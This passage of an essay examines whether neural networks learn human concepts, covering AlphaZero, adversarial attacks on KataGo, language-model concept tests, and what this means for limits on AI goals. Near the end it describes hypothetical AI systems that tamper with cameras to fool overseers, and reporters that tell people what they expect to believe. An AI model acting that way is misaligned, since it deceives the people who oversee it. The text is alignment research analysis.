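The grandmasters may instead have improved because seeing a dozen surprising solutions prompted them to look for more surprising moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that elite players already look for such moves routinely. A control group of players who studied AlphaZero's play in unrelated positions would have separated the two explanations, but the researchers made this comparison only with student networks. Each concept also had only about four puzzles at each stage, so random assignment could not guarantee equally difficult sets. The researchers describe the experiment as a proof of concept.

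The novelty score has a different weakness. It measures both sets of games in AlphaZero's representations, so it tests whether human games produce certain patterns of activity in AlphaZero, not whether people have the concept. For example, grandmasters may all know a trap so well that it never appears in their games, and the score could then count a concept related to that trap as new. The grandmasters called some of the ideas "something new" and "not natural", which is some independent evidence of novelty. But they were describing moves and plans, and a move can be surprising even if every concept behind it is familiar.

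Schut and colleagues conclude that the concepts often combine known ideas in ways that depart from the usual principles of chess. They suggest that people learn rules of thumb, such as bringing the king to safety early, that limit what they consider. AlphaZero learned no such rules from people. In the preprint, they also say that AlphaZero assumes a perfect opponent and has no reason to win quickly, while people simplify winning positions to save energy and avoid mistakes. So at least part of the difference may be in when AlphaZero and people apply concepts, rather than in which concepts they have.

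The preprint describes AlphaZero's extra knowledge as "ultimately not beyond human grasp". The study supports this only for the concepts that reached the grandmasters. Those concepts had to fit a simple linear vector and be learnable by another network from examples, so the researchers had already selected for teachability. The 97.6% of vectors that failed the first filter isn't a measure of unteachable knowledge, because many of them may have been familiar ideas or quirks of a single position. We can't estimate from this study what share of AlphaZero's knowledge people could never learn.

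### Go shapes that puzzled professionals

In *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023) looked for unfamiliar concepts in KataGo, an open-source program that has beaten top human players. They examined how much each group of stones contributes to the network's estimate of White's chance of winning.

Their method removes stones and records how the estimate changes. For two stones, the effect of having both is

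v(both) − v(first only) − v(second only) + v(neither),

where v is the logarithm of White's odds of winning. If the four values are 1.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0, the pair adds 1.1 − 0.2 − 0.3 + 0 = 0.6 beyond what the stones contribute separately. The researchers analysed ten stones at a time, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 boards to evaluate. Even then, explaining one position usually took 100 to 250 patterns. They therefore looked for smaller groups of stones that appeared in many patterns, and chose 50 of these with guidance from professional players.

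Many of the network's values made sense to the professionals. In one game, for example, adding a white stone to a group lowered the group's value for White, and the players agreed that the stone was a wasted move. Other values confused them, such as when one group of three stones favoured White by 1.00 but another group that shared two of those stones favoured Black by 1.15.

A confusing value may reflect a concept that people lack, or it may come from the method. Most of the 1,024 boards have stones missing and would never arise in play, so the network's estimates for them may be unreliable. Zhou and colleagues had to correct for one such distortion, which arose when one side had many more stones than the other. The professionals were also co-authors, and no one tested whether learning the strange shapes improved anyone's play. The study by Schut and colleagues is better evidence of knowledge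 that only machines had, because the grandmasters had to apply what they learned to new positions.

### New words for machine concepts

Schut and colleagues taught with examples because their method doesn't describe concepts in words. They also note that a new concept may need a new word. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim make this argument for language models in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), and propose inventing words for human concepts that machines handle poorly and for machine concepts that people have no words for.

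The method, *neologism learning*, adds one word to a model's vocabulary. Like every other word, the new word has an *embedding*, the list of numbers the model uses for it as input. The training data pairs requests such as "Give me a ___ answer" with answers that show the concept. Training adjusts only the new word's embedding, so the model behaves exactly as before whenever the word is absent.

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the method on Gemma 3, a language model with 4 billion parameters. They trained new words for seven simple concepts, including flattery, wrong answers and single-sentence answers. On average, using the new word moved the model's behaviour 92% of the way from its default to the training examples.

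They then asked the model what the new words meant. It offered "lack" as one of the synonyms for the word that produced single-sentence answers. The two seemed unrelated, so they tested the synonym by asking for "a lack answer". Gemma's average answer shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The word also shortened answers from a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words *machine-only synonyms*. Another was "unrivaled", which made answers somewhat more flattering.

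In these tests, the researchers chose a human concept, such as brevity, and found that the models connected it with an unexpected word. This shows that a model can respond to an ordinary word in a way that people would not predict, even when it also understands the usual meaning. Someone who wrote a limit using that word might not notice the difference. The finding is not an example of a machine concept that people lack.

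One experiment came closer to a machine concept. The researchers trained a new word for answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than a reference answer. People can't easily recognise or describe this property. With the new word in the prompt, 67% of Gemma's answers had the property, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. People can therefore ask for a property that they can't easily describe. However, the researchers had already specified the property using Gemini's probabilities, so the method did not discover it.

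Later studies have mostly used new words to control models. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) uses them to steer behaviour. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) train a new word as a label for unwanted behaviour, then remove it so that users can't type it.

### Explanations that people find afterwards

People can also explain a machine's result without looking inside the machine. In July 2026, the AI model Claude Fable helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. The conjecture held that if a function built from polynomials is reversible in a small region around every point, it is reversible as a whole. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed the counterexample with a proof checker in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian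 Conjecture*.

Anyone can check the formula with a short calculation, but nothing in the formula shows why it works. The mathematician Terence Tao writes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on the blog What's new, that the formula looks like a "massive miracle". For it to work, 1,329 coefficients have to cancel out, but a typical polynomial of the same size has only 120 coefficients to adjust.

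Tao then gives an explanation that mathematicians found after the discovery. It starts with multiplying a linear expression by a quadratic one to get a cubic. The cubic (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3), for example, can come from multiplying any one of its three factors by the product of the other two. Three different inputs therefore give the same output, so the multiplication isn't reversible as a whole. But a small change to an input moves each factor only slightly, so one can still tell which factor was the linear one. The multiplication is therefore reversible locally, once a further condition fixes the scale of the factors.

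The remaining task is to restrict the inputs to a set equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao shows by calculation that one choice works, but has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen take a different approach in *Jacobian Conjecture*. They explain why certain combinations of variables appear in the formula, but not the numbers in front of them.

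People therefore turned most of a surprising result into familiar mathematics within days. This is an encouraging sign of what people can understand, but it is not evidence about Fable's concepts, because the model may have found the formula by a completely different route and none of these authors examined its internal representations.

The same gap exists in chess. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) used language models to explain why Stockfish prefers one move to another. Each explanation was a rule, written as code, that should hold in positions after the better move but not after the weaker one. Press and Golubev tested each rule on three groups of new positions, including near misses in which the better line later went wrong. They scored each rule by its lowest accuracy on any group.

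When asked directly, the models often produced rules such as "Black has a pawn on d6", which also held in the near misses. They did better when they first built a collection of rules that held more often in winning positions than in losing ones. Fable 5's average score rose from 3.1% to 29.6%, the highest of the eight models tested. That is still below the average of about 35% expected from deciding each position by a coin toss. Fifteen titled players chose explanations from the second method 60% of the time, which could be due to chance. Press and Golubev note that their score measures how well the ideas generalise, not whether they match the engine's internal reasoning.

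### Added to the old concepts, or in place of them

The AlphaZero study mainly suggests that new concepts join existing ones rather than replace them. In layer 19, where the researchers searched for new concepts, their method also found vectors for human ones. On unseen examples, these vectors satisfied the required inequalities 99% of the time for pieces, 92% for strategic themes and 76% for Stockfish's evaluation terms, compared with about 50% for a random vector. The concept behind the bishop's detour was also statistically related to two human concepts, space and recapture.

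AlphaGo Zero is an example closer to replacement. Silver recalls that during 40 days of training it discovered the standard sequences for the corners of the board, which people had refined over thousands of years. It then stopped playing some of them in favour of its own, which professionals now study. This was a change in what the program played, though, and it may still have represented the old sequences, if only to judge that its new ones were better.

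A human concept can also survive in a network but have less influence. Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero gives less weight to material than people do, and more to space and the activity of its pieces. A probe could still find the concept of material in such a network, even though material decides fewer of the network's moves.

The search for new concepts is also poorly suited to detecting whether the network replaced old ones, because it looks for directions that explain the finished network's choices and would not reveal a concept lost during training. The study also used only positions from standard chess, as *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* points out, and an old concept and its replacement may agree on nearly all of those.

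## Testing concepts on unfamiliar cases

If two concepts agree on all ordinary cases, only an unusual case can show which one a network has, and a random test may not include one. Suppose a program's concept of a safe group of stones in Go differs from the human one in 1 position out of 100,000. A random sample of 30,000 positions would contain none of the disputed ones with probability

(1 − 1/100,000)^30,000 ≈ 0.74.

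If it did contain one, the program would still score above 99.99%, but someone who searched for strange positions could reveal the difference with a single example.

Short tests work for people because people misunderstand concepts in predictable ways. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) formalize this in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. An interpretation of a concept is any function that sorts examples into valid and invalid ones, and F_h is the set of interpretations that people might have. A *keystone* is a minimal set of questions that someone with an interpretation in F_h can answer correctly only if that interpretation is right. For example, someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one question is enough to reveal the mistake.

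A keystone is also a valid test for language models if their possible interpretations of a concept, F_l, are the same as people's. But if models can misunderstand the concept in ways that people never do, a model can pass the test and still have the wrong concept.

### Circular groups in Go

In Go, connected stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. Judging which groups are safe from capture is therefore a basic skill. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) found in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that the superhuman program KataGo makes serious mistakes about one kind of group.

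They trained an opponent, called an *adversary*, on games against fixed copies of KataGo. Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary first played an early version of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as it began to win. Its training took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures all of it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

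Like AlphaZero, KataGo combines a network with a search. Search is measured in *visits*, roughly the number of future positions examined before each move. The adversary won all 1,048 games against the network without search. It also won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits, which make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. With 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games to the adversary.

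The adversary beats KataGo by exploiting something specific that KataGo gets wrong, though the adversary is weak enough at Go to lose to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy by studying the adversary's games, then used it without computer help to win over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. The expert won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, though a professional given that advantage would almost never lose.

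Other people have used the strategy to beat several more programs, including ELF OpenGo. Probes could detect patterns such as eyes and ladders in ELF OpenGo's network almost perfectly, so a network can represent many human concepts accurately and still misjudge a group that a novice could learn to defend.

It is less clear what goes wrong inside the network. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's activity on two positions that differed by a single stone, so that the ring was complete in one and broken in the other. The activity was similar in layer 25 but differed sharply in a few parts of layer 26. The network evidently responds to the ring, but the comparison doesn't show what those parts compute.

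### Retraining and new architectures

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new version that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. It still won by capturing a ring, but in a slightly different way.

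Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training new adversaries against each. The first was KataGo's own retraining, which had since expanded. The second was nine rounds of training an adversary and then training KataGo to beat it.

The third defence changed the architecture. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board and so might have trouble with a ring that spans much of it. The researchers trained a new program with a *vision transformer*, in which each point can use information directly from every other point.

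| Program attacked | Visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| Retrained KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Retrained KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Retrained KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| Retrained KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

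The figures for December 2023 also appear in *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI. The table doesn't measure progress precisely, because the researchers put different amounts of effort into each attack. The defences did make attacks harder. A separate adversary trained against the nine-round version won 81% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096.

The vision transformer is a slightly weaker test of superhuman play, because the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes it as "just shy of superhuman" at 32,768 visits. At 512 visits, it lost 2.5% of games to an adversary that had trained only against KataGo, so convolution can't be the whole cause of the error. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may rarely reach positions that would expose the error.

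Architecture may still matter. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained a network that alternates between convolutional and transformer stages. In 720 games that began with a ring on the board, it lost to the original adversary 24% of the time, compared with 70% for a purely convolutional network. However, retrained KataGo also did well against the original adversary but not against a newly trained one, and Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary against their network. Both of their networks learned from a million human games rather than from self-play.

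The mixed network was better at *ladders* too. In a ladder, one player chases a group in a zigzag that can cross the whole board, and a distant stone can decide whether the group escapes. A probe predicted the outcome correctly 80% of the time from the mixed network and 59% from the convolutional one. The probe's uncertain answers counted as wrong, so the convolutional network may have carried more information about ladders than its score suggests.

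KataGo also has a weakness that doesn't involve rings. One of Tseng's adversaries won 91% of games at 512 visits with a "gift attack", in which KataGo lets the adversary capture two stones for no benefit. KataGo then needs to capture a stone back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the move. KataGo made this mistake even though it had trained with the rule and one of its network's inputs marks the moves that the rule forbids.

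### Six chess concepts on shuffled starting positions

Checking whether a probe still works in an unfamiliar setting is a milder test than having an adversary search for the worst cases. Chess960, for example, is a version of chess that shuffles the back-row pieces at the start, which makes memorised openings useless but leaves the strategic principles in place.

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* used it to test a network with 270 million parameters and 18 layers. The network learned from games annotated by Stockfish and plays standard chess at about 2750 Elo, a grandmaster's level, without search.

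The researchers chose six concepts, such as control of the centre and knight outposts (advanced squares where a knight is hard to dislodge). They took standard positions from an existing collection labelled by experts and built a new set of 240 Chess960 positions, 40 for each concept, labelled by strong players. They fitted three kinds of probe: a sparse vector like the one used to find new concepts in AlphaZero, a simple linear classifier, and a small neural network that reads the whole layer.

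The sparse vector was the most accurate on standard positions. This table shows its accuracy when the researchers fitted it on standard positions and tested it on each kind:

| Concept | Standard chess | Chess960 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% | 11.1 |
| Advancing the f, g and h pawns | 84.6% | 75.8% | 8.8 |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% | 11.2 |
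| Advancing the a, b and c pawns | 83.3% | 76.5% | 6.8 |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% | 7.1 |
| Control of the centre | 77.2% | 72.9% | 4.3 |

The study describes the drop as 10–20% and concludes that the network relies on memorised patterns instead of understanding the concepts. But its figures for all three kinds of probe show drops of 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points, with an average of 7.6. Accuracy fell in all 18 comparisons, so the drop is probably real, but its size is uncertain because an accuracy of 75% on 40 positions has a standard error of nearly 7 points.

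The cause is also uncertain. The probes may have responded to features that accompany a concept in standard chess, as the image probes described earlier did, even if the network represents the concept itself more reliably. The experts may also have applied the labels differently to the two sets of positions, since the sets came from different sources.

New probes fitted on Chess960 positions were often less accurate than the old ones, although refitting should have helped if the old probes were the only problem. For knight outposts, the linear classifier scored 58.9% when fitted on Chess960 and 67.9% when fitted on standard chess. The researchers suggest that Chess960 positions are harder for the network to interpret. But each new probe was fitted on at most 240 positions, while each representation contains many more numbers than that, so the probes may have had too little data.

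The network itself also plays Chess960 much worse, at close to an amateur level. The test therefore provides little evidence about how a network represents concepts in unfamiliar cases where it remains highly capable.

The study's other main finding is that concepts are harder to detect in deeper layers. Accuracy was about 70–85% in layers 2 and 5 and typically fell to 50–65% by layer 15. The researchers take this as evidence that representations become more alien as networks optimise for performance. However, they compared layers of one network, not weaker and stronger networks. The last layers have to choose a move and may drop or recode information that earlier layers have already used, as McGrath and colleagues suggested for AlphaZero. Early layers are also close to the raw board, and a probe might be able to read some of these concepts directly from the board. Comparisons with the raw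 board and an untrained network, like those in the AlphaZero study, would help to separate these explanations.

### Games with known solutions

Researchers can't count all of a program's errors in chess or Go, because nobody knows the perfect move in every position. They can in some simpler games, including Connect Four and Chomp. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) trained AlphaZero-style programs on both games and checked each move against an exact solver.

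In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square on a grid, which removes that square and everything below it and to its right. Whoever has to take the poisoned top-left square loses. On a square board, the first player has a simple way to win:

1. Choose the square diagonally next to the poisoned one. This leaves only the top row and the left column, two arms of equal length.
2. Whenever the opponent shortens one arm, shorten the other by the same amount.

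On a board with 9 rows and 10 columns, the same opening leaves arms of 8 and 9 squares, so the opponent can make them equal and win. "Cut to the diagonal square" and "leave the opponent in a losing position" give the same first move on every square board larger than a single square, but different first moves when the board has one more column.

The program's results fit this difference. In sample games on 9×9 and 10×10 boards, it matched the solver on every turn where a winning move existed, but on rectangular boards it chose a wrong first move in every game. Kong and colleagues did not establish whether the program had learned the rule about equal arms, but testing it only on square boards would not have revealed the problem.

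| Game | Moves matching the solver | Games without an error | Random positions solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 78.5% | 0 of 60 | 33 of 56 |
| Chomp, 9×10 | 60.9% | 0 of 60 | 17 of 34 |
| Chomp, 10×11 | 47.4% | 0 of 60 | 14 of 35 |

The Connect Four score is slightly too strict. The solver ranks faster wins above slower ones, so some of the moves counted as errors may only have delayed a win. But in a sample game, the program moved repeatedly between winning, drawn and losing positions. Self-play can hide such mistakes, because the opponent has the same weaknesses and may not exploit them.

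The researchers then added a training signal that favoured the solver's moves. On the 10×11 Chomp board, the program played all 60 games without an error, but it chose a wrong move in 6 of 35 random positions. The samples are small, but they show that a program can play flawlessly in the situations it normally reaches and still be wrong in others. In Connect Four, the extra signal raised agreement with the solver to 84.9%, but every game contained at least one error.

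### Defining a concept and applying it

A language model can define a concept in words, and this might seem to be good evidence of its extension. Mancoridis and colleagues tested this with seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, and 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. The researchers then gave them three tasks on the concepts they had defined correctly:

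- **Classifying examples:** the models were wrong about 28% of the time, where guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. The study doubles this figure and reports 0.55, so that guessing scores 1.
- **Writing an example that meets given constraints:** they failed 40% of the time.
- **Editing an example so that it does or doesn't fit the concept:** they also failed 40% of the time.

For instance, GPT-4o correctly explained that the first and third lines of an ABAB poem rhyme, as do the second and fourth. It then completed such a poem with a word that didn't rhyme and, when asked, said that it didn't rhyme.

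Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*. Their claim that no human would give this combination of answers is too strong. Students often memorise a definition without being able to use it, and the study did not measure how often people who can define these concepts misapply them. Some of the labels also involve judgement, such as whether a Reddit post shows a particular psychological bias. The results still show that a correct definition is weak evidence that a model will apply the concept correctly.

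A model might have a consistent concept that differs from the human one, or it might have no consistent concept. To distinguish these possibilities, the researchers asked models to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked them in a separate conversation whether the result was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself 32% of the time, but the reasoning model o3-mini did so less than 2% of the time, so language models don't inevitably contradict themselves. However, a model with a stable but wrong concept would also agree with itself, so consistency doesn't show that a model's concept is accurate.

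Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, found a wider gap when they tested whether models understand what people know and believe. In an invented example, a shopper picks up a sealed carton of milk that has gone sour. The model must say whether the shopper knows the milk is sour, and whether the shopper will buy it or put it back. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, correctly answered 99.4% of the questions about what a person knows but only 28.9% of the questions about what the person will do.

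Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would have scored 50%. The model was therefore making a systematic error, perhaps by predicting what someone who knew the truth would do. Reminding it of the person's mental state raised the score to 63.2%, which is still not far above guessing. The improvement suggests that at least some of the failure came from the model not using a distinction it could draw.

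### Do newer models do better?

Several 2026 tests included stronger models, and the gap between stating and applying a concept has narrowed on some tasks. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) compares how well models judge whether an answer is acceptable with how well they list all the acceptable answers. GPT-5.1 and a Claude Opus model judged answers with 93–96% accuracy but were worse at listing them. On simple algorithmic tasks, GPT-5.1 did 26 percentage points worse and the Claude model 8 points worse. On numerical tasks, the differences were 4 points for GPT-5.1 and 14 for the Claude model. Both models were also much worse at listing than judging on programming code. The researchers had switched off the models' reasoning, so the models might do better in normal use.

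*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) comes closer to the lake example, because models have to replace a familiar concept with a new one. In one invented world, quantities in four very different areas of physics decay at the same rate. Models had to infer this law from examples and then calculate with it. Three frontier models had five attempts each, and none passed every stage. Typically, a model named the new law correctly but then calculated the answer with a formula from ordinary physics. Fifteen attempts at one demanding task are too few to estimate how common this is, but they show that a system that learns a new rule may not use it in its decisions.

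*LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) found contrary evidence. It asked a model to learn a rule from labelled objects, state the rule and classify the objects. The stated rule and the classifications agreed closely, which suggests that both came from the same representation. The objects varied in simple ways and the rules were logical, which left less room for ambiguity than most real concepts do.

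Models given the same wording of a rule can also disagree about which cases it covers. In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026), eight frontier models each translated the same legal provisions into formal rules, and the researchers searched for cases where those rules gave different answers. One provision concerned sorting people by race from biometric data. Four models read it as exempting all such sorting by law enforcement, while the other four read it as exempting the sorting only if the data had been lawfully acquired. The two groups would give the same answer whenever the police had obtained the data lawfully.

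### Missing training or a different concept?

These failures could be gaps that more training will fill, or they could show that the network has learned a different concept. Defining a concept by its extension doesn't distinguish the two, because a wrong boundary changes the extension whatever the cause. Testing how far a correction spreads is more useful. If the network has the human concept but misapplies it in one kind of case, training on a few examples should also correct similar cases, whereas if it has learned many separate patterns, training may correct only the patterns those examples cover.

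In Go, KataGo learned to beat each adversary it trained against but then lost to the next. To people, the successive attacks look like minor variations on one trick and are about equally easy to defend against. Tseng and colleagues conclude that KataGo's representations don't seem to generalise smoothly between the variations. This would be expected if the network judged the safety of rings with several disconnected mechanisms, like the fractured representations in the skull experiment, but that is a guess because nobody has traced such mechanisms in KataGo.

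The networks may have failed because they saw too few relevant positions in training. KataGo's developers used circular positions in well under 1% of its training games, and nine rounds of attack and defence cover few of the possible rings. Finding attacks also took 18 times as much computation as training against them, which limited how many the researchers could include. Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust. The solver's corrections in Chomp are also encouraging, since they removed every error from full games on one board.

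More ordinary training is less promising. KataGo had trained for the equivalent of over 15,000 days on a single high-end graphics processor before Wang and colleagues attacked it, and it still made the error. Training on the unusual cases themselves made progress, but someone had to find those cases first.

Behaviour alone often can't settle whether a language model has a concept. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) points out that when a model defines a concept and then misapplies it, the right mechanism may be missing, unused, misapplied or overridden by another one. Each possibility calls for a different remedy. A reminder can help if the mechanism is unused, as it did for Llama, but it can't supply a missing one.

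Games also make errors unusually easy to correct. The rules of Go determine whether a ring has been captured, so every lost game contains evidence of the mistake. No such rule settles what "from the lake" means once the well opens, so a system that applies the wrong reading would not have a loss to learn from.

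## What the evidence implies for limits on AI goals

A learned limit on an AI's goals has to work in new cases before anyone has corrected it there. Its success there depends on the answers to four questions, and the evidence gets weaker with each one.

| Question | Most relevant findings | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Is the concept decodable? | Probes read many human concepts from superhuman chess networks, and often still work after further training or on another model | Most tests use concepts that people can label easily |
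| Does it keep its extension? | Probes lose a few points on shuffled chess positions, but a deliberate search defeats superhuman Go programs | Few tests look for cases where two readings diverge |
| Does the system use it? | Changing single features alters moves in Leela and answers in language models | Each test covers only a few decisions |
| Is the goal bound attached to it? | Mostly indirect, such as Leela passing over winning moves that it had found | A test needs a system with a learned limit that becomes more capable |

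The evidence is strongest that human-like concepts can be decoded from neural networks, but this is a modest requirement for a limit on AI goals. A probe needs labelled examples, and people can reliably label only the cases they understand.

The deliberate search is the more relevant test of extension, because if an AI system searches widely for good plans, its limits have to withstand a similar search.

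Experiments that change a network's internals show that concepts can affect its decisions. But in Sadeghi and Becker's study, the best direction for reading a concept was almost never the best for changing it. An engineer whose probe reads a concept accurately may therefore still not know which direction to change to test whether a limit on an AI's goals depends on that concept.

The evidence is weakest on whether a limit on an AI's goals stays tied to the same concept as the system learns more. Superhuman game programs can't provide this evidence because their only goal is to win, with no limit on how they do it. Language models do have learned restraints, such as refusing harmful requests, but the transfer studies mostly test whether a probe or steering vector for the concept still works. A direct test would train a limit into a system, teach the system enough to distinguish two interpretations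 of that limit, and then test it on cases that fit one interpretation but not the other.

### What happens to a limit when the world model changes

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent that defines its goal in terms of one world model and then replaces that model. A world model's *ontology* is the things and states it contains. If the goal refers to things missing from the new ontology, the agent can't tell which outcomes are better until it translates the goal. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*. For example, an agent might aim to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it then learns quantum physics, its new world model may not contain atoms as distinct objects.

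De Blanc's solution is a map φ from the states of the new model to those of the old one. If U gives each old state a value, the value of a new state s is U(φ(s)). The map should make the two models as interchangeable as possible. Translating a state into the other model, predicting an action's effect there, and translating the result back should give a prediction close to the original model's. The two models should also predict the same observations.

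In de Blanc's test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four places, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five places. De Blanc's program searched for a good map ten times. The best map matched left end with left end and right end with right end, and split the new middle place about equally between the two old inner places. The last column of the table adds an invented limit, a penalty of 1 for entering either of the two right-hand places in the old corridor.

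| Place in the new corridor | Matching place in the old one | Value under the goal | Penalty under the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The goal is still clear after the change, because the agent can see when it is at the right end, but the limit becomes ambiguous. The middle place now counts as half a violation. The edge of the limit ran between two places that looked the same to the agent, so the structure of the two models does not determine where the edge belongs. The map also doesn't depend on why anyone wanted the limit. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large world models.

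A developer could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensor readings, which remain available no matter what the agent learns. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people care about the world, and the readings are only a proxy for it, which the agent may manipulate.

*Ontology identification*, an article on AI alignment, discusses an agent with the seemingly precise goal of making as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. Suppose the developers know only classical physics, and the agent can only consider hypotheses in which the world is made of indivisible atoms. When the agent observes quantum effects, its simplest explanation may be that a huge computer, built of classical atoms, simulates quantum physics and controls its camera. The agent would then try to make diamonds in the imagined world outside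 the simulation and ignore the real world.

A sensible agent would conclude instead that a carbon atom is really a six-proton nucleus together with its electrons, and carry on. The article calls this step *utility rebinding* and describes it as an open problem. Rebinding can also force a decision about values, even when the concept still covers every familiar case. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, so the agent would have to decide whether carbon-14 counts. Someone who values persons, and then learns that minds consist of separate abilities, faces a similar decision about chimpanzees, which have only some of those abilities.

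Discovering new physics is an extreme case of a system changing how it represents the world. *Ontology identification* predicts that such shifts will come much earlier, when a system finds a more efficient way to represent things it already knows about. Features that emerge, fade and rotate during ordinary training are a small-scale version of these shifts.

Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, calls the general problem *model splintering*: a concept that is clear in a coarse world model splits into several possible concepts in a finer one. In a coarse model, for example, a litre of gas at a given temperature and pressure is always the same. A finer model distinguishes a litre of oxygen from a litre of nitrogen, and a rule about "a litre of gas" may no longer make sense for both. In the AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he places changes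 of ontology on a continuum with ordinary unfamiliar situations.

If Armstrong is right about the continuum, KataGo's errors are relevant to limits on AI goals even though the rules of Go never changed. The two ends of the continuum still call for different precautions, because developers can prepare a system for unfamiliar situations by varying its surroundings, but a system can draw new distinctions even when its surroundings stay the same.

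### Keeping the concept and pursuing a substitute

A limit can also fail when the network still represents its concept accurately. Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), uses people as an example. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, and worked through drives such as hunger and sexual desire. People now have an accurate concept of genetic fitness, which they can apply to new cases and use in biology, yet they also use contraception. In terms of the four questions, the concept is decodable, has the right extension and is in use, but people's goals are not attached to it.

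One weakness of the comparison is that developers can train a limit into a system that already has the relevant concept. Natural selection could not attach the drives to a concept of fitness because the drives evolved long before that concept existed.

But training may still attach the limit to something other than the intended concept. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth points out that people's values mostly concern things they infer and can't observe directly, such as whether a stranger is happy. Suppose an AI system shows people pictures from possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. People rank a world low if the pictures include news coverage of mass graves, but they don't notice a mass killing that the pictures leave out. The system may conclude that people want mass killings kept out of the news. It could make this mistake even with a good concept of mass killing, because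 the rankings depend on what people saw.

Wentworth's *pointers problem* is how to work out what, if anything, a concept in one world model corresponds to in another model or in the world. Some concepts correspond to nothing. For example, a person may care about the happiness of ghosts, but an AI system can't learn how to make ghosts happy, however much it observes. The concept "tree" is more likely to have a counterpart, because examining one tree gives information about others, and a very different mind could notice the same pattern.

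Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) illustrate the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* with a hypothetical AI system that operates a vault protecting a diamond. The system predicts what the camera will show after each possible plan, and chooses plans whose predicted pictures people like. A plan that replaces the camera's picture with a fake would therefore look as good as one that protects the diamond.

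The developers therefore add a *reporter*, which answers questions using the system's internal predictions. They train it on cases simple enough for people to know the answer, including clumsy attempts at tampering. This training could produce either a *direct translator*, which finds what the system has predicted about the diamond and puts it in human terms, or a *human simulator*, which predicts what a person would believe after watching the video.

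| Case | Is the diamond there? | Direct translator's answer | Human simulator's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, no theft | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training, obvious theft | No | No | No |
| Later, theft behind a convincing fake picture | No | No | Yes |

Both reporters answer every training question correctly. If people mislabel some of the training cases, the human simulator fits the labels better, because it reproduces their mistakes.

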